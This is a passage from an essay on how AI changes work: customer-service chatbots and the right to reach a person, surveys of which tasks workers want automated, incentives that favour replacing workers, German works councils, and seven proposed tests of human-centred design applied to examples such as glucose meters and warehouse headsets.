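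Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that people might ask more questions if customer service improved, because they may now avoid it, expecting long waits and poor help. AI also creates some new tasks. One manager told them that skilled agents in some contact centres already review AI suggestions and write better ones. These are possibilities rather than measured effects, and reviewing suggestions will probably occupy fewer people than answering customers did.

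Growing companies do not necessarily redeploy their staff either. Klarna (2026) says that its revenue rose by 104 per cent between late 2022 and late 2025, while its headcount fell by 49 per cent. A company growing that fast could presumably have found work for more of its people, even if not in customer service, but it chose to let them leave and raise the pay of those who stayed.

Public services often face the opposite situation. A council may have a long waiting list for home visits, as well as call-centre staff who could learn to help with them, but the visits bring in no revenue. Redeploying the staff therefore takes a budget as well as unmet need. An employer with neither can at least avoid dismissals by not replacing staff who leave, although the people it would have hired still lose out. Contact centres can shrink quickly this way because they lose a large share of their agents each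 year (60 per cent, by industry estimates that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite).

### When customers want a person

A customer may talk to a person only because that is how the company provides answers. If so, a fast and correct chatbot is an improvement. Someone who wants to know whether a payment arrived loses nothing when software confirms it at midnight, and avoids waiting for an agent busy with several other chats.

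In other cases, human contact is part of what the customer wants. A widow closing her husband's account may want somebody to acknowledge why she is calling. A fraud victim may want reassurance from somebody who can understand the fear and take responsibility for the case. Someone asking for an exception to the rules mainly needs an employee with the authority to make one.

People say they dislike AI in customer service, but surveys often don't show exactly why. In December 2023 the research company Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers, and 64 per cent said they would prefer companies not to use it. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. Customers with that worry might still be happy to use a chatbot that either solves their problem or quickly passes them to a person. The survey is also three years old, and chatbots have improved a lot since.

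Merely knowing that they are talking to a machine can change how customers respond. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a human or a voice chatbot. When customers did not know that the caller was a machine, the chatbot sold as well as skilled employees and about four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, sales fell by almost 80 per cent.

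The chatbot's competence doesn't explain the difference, because the conversation had the same purpose whether or not customers knew they were talking to a machine. Those who knew were curter and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. But these were unsolicited sales calls, and it is easier to hang up on a machine than on a person. The result doesn't show that someone with a lost parcel would reject a chatbot that could find it. It also doesn't justify hiding the machine, since customers who didn't know lost the chance to avoid it, which many of them evidently would have preferred.

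The software company's agents are an intermediate case. Their customers dealt with a person whose replies came partly from AI, and became politer. The assistant was trained to favour empathetic wording, so some of the warmth customers responded to may have come from the software. This serves customers well if they want kind words and a working payroll system, but if they want somebody to have thought about their problem, it depends on how much thinking the agent still does.

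Siemiatkowski compares human support to handmade furniture, which people valued more once factories made furniture cheap. AI would provide the cheap service, and human contact would become a "VIP experience". Klarna now recruits some of its customers as part-time agents to provide this contact, and he says satisfaction with them is "through the roof". He also says Klarna should offer a person to everyone who wants one, which is hard to reconcile with VIP treatment. If companies reserve people for their most valuable customers, a customer who can't pay an instalment may need a person more but be less likely to get one.

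### Rights to reach a person

Some laws now limit how far companies can automate customer service. In December 2025, Spain adopted a law that requires large companies and providers of basic services such as energy to let customers speak to a person on request, and gave them a year to adapt. In the United States, two senators introduced a bill in 2025 that would require call centres to disclose when they use AI and to transfer customers to a person in the country on request.

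The EU has more specific rules for finance. Since June 2026, a directive on financial services sold at a distance has required member states to give customers a right to human help before they sign a contract, if the company explains it through online tools such as chatbots. Under the new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, people whose creditworthiness a company assesses by automated means can ask for a person to explain the assessment, hear their point of view and review the decision. Klarna's chatbot has been able to explain refusals since 2025, but the law still entitles customers to ask a person for an explanation.

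Companies are also responsible for what their chatbots tell people. As Ivanova recounts, Air Canada had to pay a customer back $880 after its chatbot invented a refund policy, even though the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's actions.

A right to reach a person does little for a customer if that person can only read out the chatbot's answer. The credit directive goes beyond this right by entitling the customer to a review. Someone with a lost parcel or a disputed fee needs an agent who can look into the case and change the outcome, and a company that has cut its support staff to a minimum may have few such agents left.

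## Who decides which tasks AI takes over

Employers usually decide which tasks to hand to AI, choosing from the tools that software companies offer. A Stanford University team asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations across the United States which of their tasks they wanted AI to take over, and compared their answers with what 52 AI experts thought the technology could do (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025, *Future of Work with AI Agents*).

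### What workers want

The resulting database, WORKBank, covers 844 tasks that people can do on a computer, taken from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Workers first talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview, then rated tasks they knew from experience. They had to consider whether they enjoyed a task and whether they feared for their job before rating how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). At least two experts rated how well current AI agents could do each task.

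Workers and experts also placed each task on the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

- H1: the AI agent does the task alone.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to do its best work.
- H3: the person and the agent are equal partners, and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

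Shao and colleagues' five-level scale ranks tasks by how much they need a person, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale ranks systems by how much the computer does. Shao and colleagues treat the first two levels as automation and the other three as augmentation, and they don't consider a higher level better in itself.

For 46.1 per cent of tasks, workers' average wish for automation was above 3, which the study counts as a positive attitude. Only 7 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more and only 6 per cent averaged 2 or less, so the 46.1 per cent figure depends heavily on the cutoff of 3. A rating of 3 already meant that a worker "moderately" wanted the task automated. The averages are also rough, because each task received only about eight ratings.

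Workers most often wanted automation to free up time for high-value work, a reason they gave in 69 per cent of the ratings of 3 or more. They cited repetitiveness and the hope of better quality in 47 per cent each, and stress in 26 per cent. These workers assumed that they would keep the time they saved, but others are less trusting. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its models. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), one executive found that employees were hiding how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs.

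Workers in arts, design and media were the most resistant to automation, viewing it positively for only 17 per cent of their tasks. One wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious, but added, "No content creation." Across all occupations, people were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was weak (−0.28).

Workers in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2 per cent) most often chose H3, an equal partnership. This doesn't necessarily mean they wanted a partnership with AI, because the question asked how much collaboration a task would *need*, and the third answer was "moderate collaboration needed". Comparing workers' answers with the experts' is more informative, since both groups used the same scale. They agreed on 27 per cent of tasks, and workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5 per cent. Editors were the only occupation whose members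 mostly chose H5.

### Four zones

Shao and colleagues combined workers' wishes with the experts' ratings of AI's ability to sort the tasks into four zones:

| Zone | Do workers want automation? | Could AI do it in early 2025? | What the study recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Light | Yes | Yes | Use AI agents here first |
| Red Light | No | Yes | Be cautious |
| R&D Opportunity | Yes | No | Develop the technology |
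| Low Priority | No | No | Leave for later |

The experts gave their ratings in the first months of 2025, and some are now out of date. Mathematicians were one of only two occupations that the experts mostly rated H5, the level for work that requires continuous human involvement. Claude has since written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic (2026) reports that it worked largely autonomously for 11 days. Such work no longer requires continuous human involvement, though mathematicians do much else.

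Agents have also become part of ordinary office work, at least in the companies that make them. In August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

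Better AI moves tasks between the zones even if workers' wishes stay the same. Tasks in the R&D Opportunity Zone move to Green Light, which should please the workers who wanted help with them. But tasks in the Low Priority Zone, which workers don't want automated, move to Red Light. In early 2025 no employer had to decide whether to respect those wishes, because the software couldn't do the tasks, but more employers now face that decision.

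Workers' desire to have a task automated was also only weakly correlated (0.17) with AI's ability to do it, so progress in AI is unlikely to be concentrated in the tasks that workers most want to lose.

### Whether AI takes the enjoyable tasks

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the main conference on human–computer interaction in April 2026, suggests that AI may even be more likely to take over tasks people like. The researchers asked 202 American workers 33 questions about tasks they knew well, 171 in all, including whether a task made them happy, helped them build relationships or existed only to satisfy bureaucracy. To cover more occupations, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answer the same questions as a worker might for 10,131 tasks.

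They then used an index based on patents to separate tasks more "exposed" to AI from those less exposed. A task is exposed if AI could plausibly do it or greatly speed it up, so a person may still do it. For example, an art director's first layouts were exposed, while counselling students was not. The exposed tasks scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work, while the less exposed tasks scored higher for emotional awareness, meeting people in person, building relationships and social connection.

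This finding suggests that AI does leave human contact to people, as is usually promised, but it casts doubt on the other half of the promise, that machines will take the drudgery. Ranjit and colleagues think "mass demoralization" is a more central risk than mass unemployment. They imagine a marketing specialist whose AI assistant turns a short prompt into a full campaign. The specialist still has a job, but spends more of it correcting the AI's ideas than coming up with new ones.

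The study covered 10,131 tasks, but its evidence is weaker than that sample size might imply because GPT-4o supplied most of the ratings, and a language model has never enjoyed or dreaded work. When the researchers used only people's ratings, the results for happiness and freedom held but the result for creativity did not. They also counted differences as small as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Patents are an imperfect guide to what employers will use.

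Ranjit and colleagues also asked 197 developers how they would design AI for these tasks. The widest disagreement was that workers wanted a straightforward system while developers wanted a polite one, and this gap was significant in 16 of the 19 sectors. Developers also favoured strictness where workers wanted tolerance, especially in education and social services. A teacher may have good reasons to accept an essay two days late, and software that enforces the deadline takes that decision away from the teacher. Both groups wanted AI that people could challenge. However, most of the developers held ordinary software, data or IT jobs, so their preferences may differ from those of the people who design the leading AI products.

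### What AI companies aim for

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the technology it was founded to build, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI says that AGI should benefit everyone, but the definition is a technical milestone based on comparing machines with the people who now do the work. A system that made a nurse twice as good at nursing but was useless without the nurse would therefore not count as AGI.

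Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2025, builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise. Its stated goal is the full automation of the economy. At its launch, one of its founders estimated the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the total that the world's workers are paid.

Other companies say they build for collaboration. The founders of humans&, who include former researchers at Anthropic and xAI, call it a human-centric laboratory and want AI that helps people work with one another. Microsoft calls its workplace assistant Copilot, and in November 2025 its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, set out a plan for "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays within limits and serves people. Three months later he predicted that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers within 12 to 18 months. These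 statements are compatible, because software can remain under human control and serve people in general while doing most of the work that some of them are paid to do.

Shao and colleagues used an AI model to match companies backed by Y Combinator, a well-known investor in start-ups, to the tasks in WORKBank. They found that 41.0 per cent of the matches were in the Red Light and Low Priority zones, where workers had little wish for automation. The number of companies per task did not differ significantly between the zones, which suggests that founders and investors paid little attention to workers' wishes, rather than seeking out tasks workers wanted to keep. The companies concentrated on software development and business analysis.

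Employers then decide how to use the products. Of the companies Anthropic interviewed, two-thirds had reduced hiring because of AI, but only two companies had cut posts and dismissed the people in them, according to Huxiu. Of the uses of AI that had a clear benefit, 55 per cent raised the company's output and 19 per cent cut its costs. Only 7 per cent directly benefited employees, and 1 per cent gave them more rest.

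*The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) cites a headline from the same research about moving people to "the tasks that AI can't yet accomplish". An employer who follows this approach has to redefine jobs whenever the software improves, and leaves people with the remaining tasks, whether or not they like them or do them well.

### What people hand over to Claude

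For its Economic Index, Anthropic uses software to sort a sample of conversations with Claude into five types. Two count as automation: "directive" use, in which someone hands over a whole task such as translating a document, and a "feedback loop", in which someone, for example, asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. The other three count as augmentation: working on a task with Claude over several rounds, having it check the user's work, and using it to learn.

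PPC Land reports that 53 per cent of conversations on Anthropic's chat service counted as augmentation in February 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports that in November 2025, 52 per cent counted as augmentation and 45 per cent as automation.

Organisations that build Claude into their own software use it differently from people who chat with it. In September 2025 Anthropic classified 77 per cent of these organisations' use as automation. In a chat, the person chooses what to hand over with each request, but when a company builds Claude into its billing system, somebody makes that choice once for all the staff.

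The automated share of this business use had fallen sharply by February 2026. By then Claude Code accounted for much more of the traffic, and it splits a job into many small requests that the index labels separately. The fall may therefore reflect this labelling more than any change in what employers want to automate.

The product also influences how much people delegate. The index's June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people who used the chat service and its companion app to produce a blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human request. People who choose Claude Code may want to delegate more, but the gap is a reason not to treat the shares as a simple record of what users want.

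The June edition also surveyed about 9,700 users on what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half described meaningful work alongside AI, and just over half hoped it would take over the tedious parts of their jobs and leave them more free time, so many evidently wanted both. Those who delegated the most to AI were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work.

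The respondents were less optimistic about other people's jobs than about their own. Only a tenth thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chances of losing theirs above 60 per cent. The respondents were not typical workers. About 30 per cent had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of employed Americans, and only 12 per cent were women.

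### Why the market may build too little pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues expect companies to invest too little in pro-worker AI, which makes people's expertise more valuable. They blame the incentives of employers and developers, path dependence, and an ideology that favours automation.

A hypothetical airline shows how incentives could favour replacing workers. The airline pays a mechanic $79,000 a year. One AI tool would let it replace the mechanic with an untrained person on $45,000, saving $34,000 a year. If the mechanic then finds other work at $45,000, the airline gains exactly what the mechanic loses, and the same repairs get done. A second tool, at the same price, would let the mechanic diagnose rare faults, which is worth $40,000 a year to the airline. But rival airlines also want people with that skill, so the airline would have to raise the mechanic's pay by $25,000 and would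 keep only $15,000 of the gain. The airline therefore buys the first tool, although only the second creates new value.

The market failure is that nobody buys the second tool, because the airline would pay for all of it and receive less than half of the benefit. Moving $34,000 from a mechanic to an airline is not in itself a market failure, and passengers may receive some of that money through cheaper tickets. Developers notice which tools sell, and they can also demonstrate a smaller payroll to a customer more easily than a mechanic's better judgement, which may take years to show.

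Path dependence means that earlier choices make some later ones easier. Engineers who have spent years building systems to match human performance, and tests to measure it, will find another such system easier to build than something unfamiliar. On ideology, Acemoglu and colleagues think the AI community treats machines that surpass all human abilities as its highest goal. They admit that, as economists, they have little idea how to change this ideology.

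They say more about incentives and consider nine policies, including tax reform, stronger competition, investment in health care and education, and legal protection for workers' expertise. Such protection might have helped the call-centre agents whose best conversations trained an assistant for their colleagues.

Anthropic's interviews offer some evidence against the theory. Companies said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it, and they reported higher output far more often than lower costs. A company that wants more output has a reason to keep its skilled staff and extend what they can do. But the interviewees all worked for Anthropic's customers, and most of their companies were hiring fewer people.

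### The case for automating everything

Mechanize's founders reject the idea that AI should preserve the value of human labour. They argue that full automation would produce enormous abundance, including goods and services that nobody can yet imagine, and that wages are only one source of income. Pensioners, shareholders and people on benefits already live partly or wholly on other income.

This argument deserves more respect than advocates of human-centred AI usually give it. Expertise that earns high wages is expensive for everyone who needs it. If software could give sound legal advice for the price of a coffee, lawyers would lose income, but far more people could enforce their rights. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves point out that measuring blood sugar used to take extensive expertise and that automation has made it cheap and nearly effortless. Many people would also quit their jobs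 tomorrow if they could afford to.

Whether people would become freer depends on who receives the income. Suppose wages make up 60 of 100 units of national income, and full automation doubles the total to 200 while wages fall to zero. The government could leave everyone at least as well off as before by collecting 60 of the 200 units, or 30 per cent, and using them to replace every lost wage. Owners of machines and other capital would still have 140 units, up from 40.

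It is easy to calculate how the gains could be shared, but somebody would have to make the owners pay. In describing the Turing Trap, Brynjolfsson worried that people whose work nobody needs would lack the power to demand a share. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which models the American economy in 2030, also finds that sharing the gains is the main difficulty if AI advances very fast. In its fastest-growth scenarios, society is far wealthier, but knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer. In scenarios with growth up to about twice the normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise.

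Higher incomes do not automatically give people more leisure. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would need to work only about 15 hours a week. Incomes in rich countries have grown roughly as much as he expected, yet most full-time employees still work more than twice that.

### When workers and the public disagree

WORKBank asked only workers, and the people those workers serve may want something else. A radiologist might enjoy reading mammograms and prefer to keep the old system of two human readers. But if AI helps find more of the dangerous cancers, the woman being screened has more at stake than the radiologist, whose job satisfaction is a poor reason to refuse her the better test.

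Conflict can also arise when workers want to automate a task that customers want a person to do. In a quarter of the ratings that favoured automation, workers said the task was stressful. Talking to a distressed fraud victim is stressful, for example, and some agents would gladly leave it to a chatbot, but the victim may want a person for that call more than for any other.

Workers don't agree either. Experienced mechanics may oppose a tool that lets juniors take on harder repairs, while the juniors would welcome it. A vote among current staff also leaves out people who want to enter the occupation but can't.

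Workers shouldn't have the final say on whether a patient or customer gets a better service. They have a much stronger claim to influence how an employer monitors them, how fast they must work and what happens to them if their tasks disappear, because they suffer most if those decisions are bad. They also know things about their work that a manager or developer can easily miss, such as how much thinking goes into a case note.

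### A binding say for staff

Employers can consult workers about automation without changing their plans. Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, suppliers and technical teams usually choose which tasks to automate before workers can take part. They want organisations to give workers some say over which groups of tasks are considered for automation, for example through collective bargaining or elected technology representatives.

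German law gives employees more say on some questions. Employees in any workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. The employer must tell the council about plans to use AI, early enough for its objections to affect them, and the council can call in an expert on AI at the employer's expense. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer also needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts interpret this broadly, so it covers most software that records what its users do. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board makes a binding decision. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a neutral chair can break a tie.

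Suppose a German insurer wants an AI agent to propose decisions on claims, and the software logs how often each employee overrules it. The works council could refuse to agree unless the insurer promised not to use those figures to assess individuals, so that employees could overrule the agent without worrying about their record. A council could also object to managers using AI-generated reports on workloads and error rates to question staff about any drop in efficiency, as Huxiu describes at one of the American companies.

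The law gives staff much less power over automation itself. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, partly because the employer could not see what they did there. Employers with more than 20 staff must negotiate with the works council over plans that would fundamentally change the business. The conciliation board can usually impose compensation for people who lose out, but it can't forbid the change. Fewer than half of Germany's employees have a works council.

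Even so, the council can use its say over monitoring to bargain over other matters. The insurer can't lawfully switch on its agent until it has an agreement with the council or a ruling from the board, which may take months. To avoid the delay, it may accept conditions that the council could not have imposed, such as leaving disputed claims with its staff or retraining the people whose tasks the agent takes.

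## Criteria that separate human-centred design from plain automation

A works council that can hold up an AI system has to know which conditions to ask for. A hospital or local authority that is about to buy one has the same problem. Seven tests cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Does the tool take over chores, or the expertise that earns people their pay?
2. Did the employer decide in advance how to use the freed time, and does it measure where the time went?
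3. Can someone understand, change and stop the system?
4. Can the person it serves reach a human?
5. Do people keep up the skills they still need?
6. Did the people it affects have a say?
7. Does the employer judge success by outcomes for people, or only by cost and speed?

The criteria apply to a system in a particular workplace, because the same machine can change jobs differently from one workplace to another. *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond* (Parker and Grote, 2020) describes a study of two hospitals that introduced CT scanners. In one, the technologists who ran the scanners gained influence, while in the other the radiologists remained more central.

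### Where the tests come from

The international standard for human-centred design, ISO 9241-210 (*Ergonomics of human-system interaction*, 2019), requires designers to start from an understanding of users, their tasks and their surroundings, to involve users throughout, and to keep revising the design in response to users' evaluations. Designers must also identify people the system affects indirectly. The standard includes a checklist that a company can use to support a claim of conformance.

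ISO defines human-centred design as design that aims to make systems more usable. A usable system lets particular users achieve particular goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction. The definition doesn't specify who chooses those goals, so a program for deciding which employees to dismiss could meet it if the program were accurate and pleasant to use.

Research on work design looks at the job that remains once the technology is in place. Parker and Grote group the features of a job into five categories: autonomy, use of skills, feedback, contact with other people, and demands such as workload and monitoring. They conclude that technology has no predetermined effect on any of these, so employers can choose how it changes the job, though most don't actively consider that choice.

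KOMPASS, a method that researchers in Zurich developed in the 1990s, applies this research to the division of tasks between people and machines. Grote, Waefler and colleagues (2002), in *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool*, criticise three common ways of dividing them:

- By cost, which ignores things that are hard to price, such as know-how.
- By leftovers, where engineers automate all they can and people get the rest.
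- By comparison, where each task goes to whichever does it better.

The first two approaches produce human jobs by accident. Comparison can create jobs that nobody can do, although it sounds more sensible. If a machine controls a process because people are too slow, the person who supervises it must still follow the process in real time. With KOMPASS, designers instead consider what people and machines could achieve together, using criteria for the whole work system, each person's job and the interaction between person and machine.

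The third source is *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023), from Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies, academics and non-governmental organisations. It lists 10 signs that an AI system may benefit workers and society and 18 signs that it may harm them. The guidelines focus on whether the system increases demand for labour and improves the quality of jobs. Acemoglu sat on the steering committee, so the guidelines' overlap with his idea of "pro-worker" AI is not independent support for it.

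The tests of expertise, control, skills and having a say have close equivalents in these methods. The test of access to a human takes a safeguard that Partnership on AI describes mainly for workers and extends it to customers and patients. The test of outcomes combines ISO's evaluation by users with Brown's view that public services should judge productivity by results such as less reoffending. The test of freed time is new and responds to the evidence on AI scribes and call centres. The closest published idea is Partnership on AI's advice to share productivity gains with workers. The choice of these seven tests, most of the indicators below and the ways to fake them are also a new synthesis that nobody has yet validated.

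### Expertise and freed time

Partnership on AI distinguishes a job's core tasks from the rest, and treats the loss of more than 10 per cent of a job's tasks, weighted by their importance to the final result, as a warning sign. Suppose writing up visits takes 30 per cent of a social worker's week but contributes 8 per cent of the value of the work, while judging risk takes 5 per cent of the week and contributes 40 per cent of the value. An AI scribe that did all the writing would stay below the threshold, but software that judged risk would far exceed it.

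An evaluator could record these weights before the employer introduces the tool, then check a year later whether the employer advertises the job at lower pay or with fewer required qualifications. An employer could cheat by calling a core task "admin", or by introducing the software in four updates that each automate 8 per cent of the job without disclosing the 32 per cent total. Letting staff set the weights and adding up the updates would make both kinds of cheating harder.

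Economists have a neater criterion, which Partnership on AI also uses. An AI system complements a group of workers if demand for their labour rises when the system gets cheaper, and substitutes for them if demand falls. A buyer can't observe this in advance. A Partnership on AI staff member wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that robust practical methods for telling the two apart are "hard to come by".

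To assess how freed time is used, an evaluator needs a written decision on its use, made before the purchase, and surveys of working time before and after the purchase. If a team of ten saves 40 hours a week and its time with families rises from 74 hours to 80, only 6 of the hours saved, or 15 per cent, have gone to families. The employer can hide this by publishing only the 40-hour figure. It can also stop measuring after the pilot, before managers have had time to raise caseloads.

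The decision can favour workers instead of clients. Partnership on AI would welcome higher wages, longer paid leave or a shorter week for the same pay. It also wants employers to recognise and pay for the extra work that AI creates, such as correcting its errors, so the survey should count that work too.

### Control and access to a person

Parker and Grote endorse the principle that people should be held accountable for a process only if they can understand, predict and influence it. KOMPASS adds the more detailed criterion of whether people can choose when, where and how to carry out each step, and how much attention to give it.

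Control can also improve results. Parker and Grote cite a 1990 study of automated manufacturing machines in which some operators could deal with problems themselves and others had to leave them to specialists. When operators could step in, the machines performed better and they had higher well-being, especially where production was less predictable.

Planting errors is a good test here too. An evaluator could record how many the staff catch at their normal pace, and how many of their corrections stand. An employer can fake this test by planting only obvious errors, or by installing a stop button but setting a quota that staff can't meet if they press it.

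The person in control doesn't have to be the one using the system. Parker and Grote also cite an experiment in which a design that gave people no chance to intervene was safer than two designs that gave them the final say. They report the argument that accountability should then move to the system's designers and the organisation that runs it. An engineer or manager who can change or stop the system may satisfy the test, as long as the employer doesn't blame the operator when the system fails.

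In *What if AI could bring out the best in people*, Sutherland (2026) points out that a company may see fewer calls after it introduces a chatbot, but that this count leaves out customers who give up halfway through a form. Sutherland, who works on a commercial AI assistant, would instead count completed forms and check whether customers in difficulty reached a person.

Suppose 1,000 customers ask to speak to a person, 600 give up while waiting, and 380 of the remaining 400 get help. The company can report a success rate of 95 per cent by counting only those who waited, although only 38 per cent of those who asked got help. An evaluator should therefore count from the first request, perhaps by making test calls. The evaluator should also record how often the employee who answers changes the outcome, because otherwise a company could pass by hiring people to read out the chatbot's answers.

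### Skills, influence and outcomes

Aviation has the most experience of maintaining skills that people rarely use once work is automated. Pilots' manual flying deteriorated in highly automated aircraft, and regulators recommended regular manual flying and extensive simulator practice. Other occupations may notice the problem later. Parker and Grote describe research on robotic surgery, in which senior surgeons did more of the work and trainees got less practice. Some trainees finished training legally allowed to perform robotic procedures but without the skill to do so.

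Old cases with known outcomes can be used to test staff as well as to train them. An evaluator could have staff judge some of these cases before the AI is introduced and then once a year without its help, and report newcomers' results separately. The easy way to fake this check is to count training courses instead. An employer could also test only experienced staff, or leave the AI on during the test.

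It is also easy to exaggerate how much say people had. ISO asks for active involvement, but lets users take part just by supplying relevant data or evaluating solutions. Partnership on AI asks for much more, including the power to end a project that would cause unacceptable harm and protection from reprisals for speaking freely. It warns that without such conditions, consultation can cover up problems with "a veneer of worker credibility". Its *Practicing Inclusivity in AI* calls this kind of abuse "participant-washing".

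The useful records for this test are the dates of the first consultation and the contract, and a list of objections with what the employer changed in response. An employer can fake the test by signing the contract before consulting anyone, or by consulting only enthusiasts.

Even people who believe in human-centred design can overlook the users. In *Human-Centred Collaborative System Supporting JIT Delivery in Manufacturing*, Černetič and Blatnik (2005) used KOMPASS to evaluate software that managed deliveries of about 360 components in a Slovenian electricity-meter factory. The system scored "very good" on average for the quality of individual jobs, but the scores came from an interview with the staff who developed and maintained the software. The paper lists no assembly workers among the participants.

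Leaving people out can also mean missing a better way to organise the work. When one hospital introduced a surgical robot, scrub nurses complained that they could only lay out the instruments and clean up afterwards. Then a frustrated junior doctor asked a senior nurse to assist so that he could use the robot's console. She became very good at assisting, and the nurses ended up with a larger role than before the robot. Parker and Grote tell this story to show that hospitals could plan such roles from the start.

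The evaluator should record at least one outcome that matters to the people served, such as whether a family got the support it needed, and compare it with the outcome for similar people without the system. The employer should name this outcome before seeing any data. Otherwise it can pick whichever figure improved, or present an activity, such as the number of visits, as a benefit. Satisfaction surveys can mislead in the same way as call counts if they reach only people who didn't give up.

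### The blood-glucose meter

A home blood-glucose meter fully automates a task and still gives its user more freedom. A person with diabetes puts a drop of blood on a strip, and the meter shows the sugar level within seconds, without anyone reviewing it first.

The meter has at least two signs of risk under Partnership on AI's criteria. It takes over a core task of laboratory staff, and it turns paid work into unpaid work for the customer, as a self-checkout till does. But the patient gains far more than the shopper. A patient with a meter can check their blood sugar before a meal or a long drive without arranging the day around a clinic's opening hours.

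Users can't change a glucose meter's calculations, and few could explain how it works. But they can repeat a doubtful test, compare the meter with a laboratory result or stop using it. The meter automates only the measurement, so users still decide what to eat and, with their doctor's advice, how much insulin to take.

The manufacturer may never have consulted this patient, and no employer planned how to use the time saved. Neither omission matters much, because the patient chose to use the meter and keeps the time. The laboratory technician had no such choice. The meter is human-centred for the patient but plain automation for the technician, so anyone judging a system has to specify which people the judgement is about.

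### The warehouse headset

Warehouse workers who pick goods for customers' orders often wear headsets that give them instructions. According to Shopify, which sells software to online shops, the headset gives the location of an item and the quantity to take. The worker reads out a code to confirm the pick, and after the last item of an order the software sends them to the packing station or straight to the next task.

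A person takes part in every step, and the software waits for the spoken code before it continues. A human in the loop is supposed to check the software, but here the software uses the code to check the worker, who has almost nothing to decide.

A good headset could still do well by ISO's definition of usability, since it leaves both hands free, gives clear instructions and catches mistakes. The job would rate much lower on KOMPASS, because it offers little planning, variety or choice about timing. Shopify lists faster training of new employees among the benefits. That helps people who need a job quickly, but makes an experienced worker's knowledge of the warehouse less valuable.

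An employer could keep the headset and still improve the job, for example by letting workers choose which order to collect next. The *Comparative study on the effects of granting more decision autonomy* tested giving warehouse workers more autonomy in two settings. It reports that workers benefited and productivity stayed stable, but that both results depend on careful design. The headset may therefore not need to dictate every move for the work to stay efficient.

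### Necessary, sufficient or a matter of degree

The two examples show that a human in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for human-centred design. The meter is human-centred even though it measures without a human in the loop, and the headset is not, even though it has one all day.

Human-centred design always requires that people can control the system and that someone checks whether it helps them. The convenience of a glucose meter would not make up for the danger of connecting it to an insulin pump that nobody could stop. Its speed and low price would not show that it helped patients unless someone had also checked that its readings were accurate enough.

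Other tests become necessary in particular circumstances:

- Access to a human is necessary when a system makes decisions about people or could leave them without help. The meter can show a reading without a nurse, but a patient with an alarming reading must be able to reach one.
- Keeping up skills is necessary when people have to check the system or take over from it. Patients don't need to know laboratory chemistry, but somebody must be able to tell when meters are wrong.
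- A say for those affected, and a decision about freed time, are necessary when an employer can make people use the system. A patient can put the meter in a drawer, whereas a worker who takes off the headset may lose the job.

Systems can meet the test of expertise to different degrees. A tool that replaces expertise isn't automatically bad, since hardly anyone would give up glucose meters to protect laboratory work. But the more expertise it replaces, the more the employer should have to show that others benefit and that the people who lose work get something in return. Systems that meet the minimum for the remaining tests can also differ in how well they do. For example, a customer who reaches a person in two minutes is better off than one who waits an hour.

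No single test is enough. A warehouse could consult its workers about the headset, measure whether customers received the right goods and have a person answer every complaint, yet still leave the workers nothing to decide. Passing all seven tests would be strong evidence of human-centred design, but Partnership on AI warns that its own, much longer list gives early indications rather than guarantees.

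Combining the results into one score would be a mistake. Černetič and Blatnik rated each criterion from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent"), weighted the ratings by importance and reported averages. With equal weights, a system that scored 5 on six tests and 1 on control would average 4.4, better than "very good", even if nobody could stop it. Partnership on AI rejects offsetting harms with benefits in this way, because the people who benefit are often not the people harmed. It wants a plan for each risk, starting with the most severe.

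### The tests applied to four cases

In the table, "not measured" means there is no answer in the studies or, for Klarna and IKEA, in the companies' own statements. The AI scribes column combines many products and employers, so an individual hospital or council could do better or worse than the column shows.

| Test | AI scribes | MASAI breast screening | Klarna's chatbot | IKEA's chatbot and retraining |
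|---|---|---|---|---|
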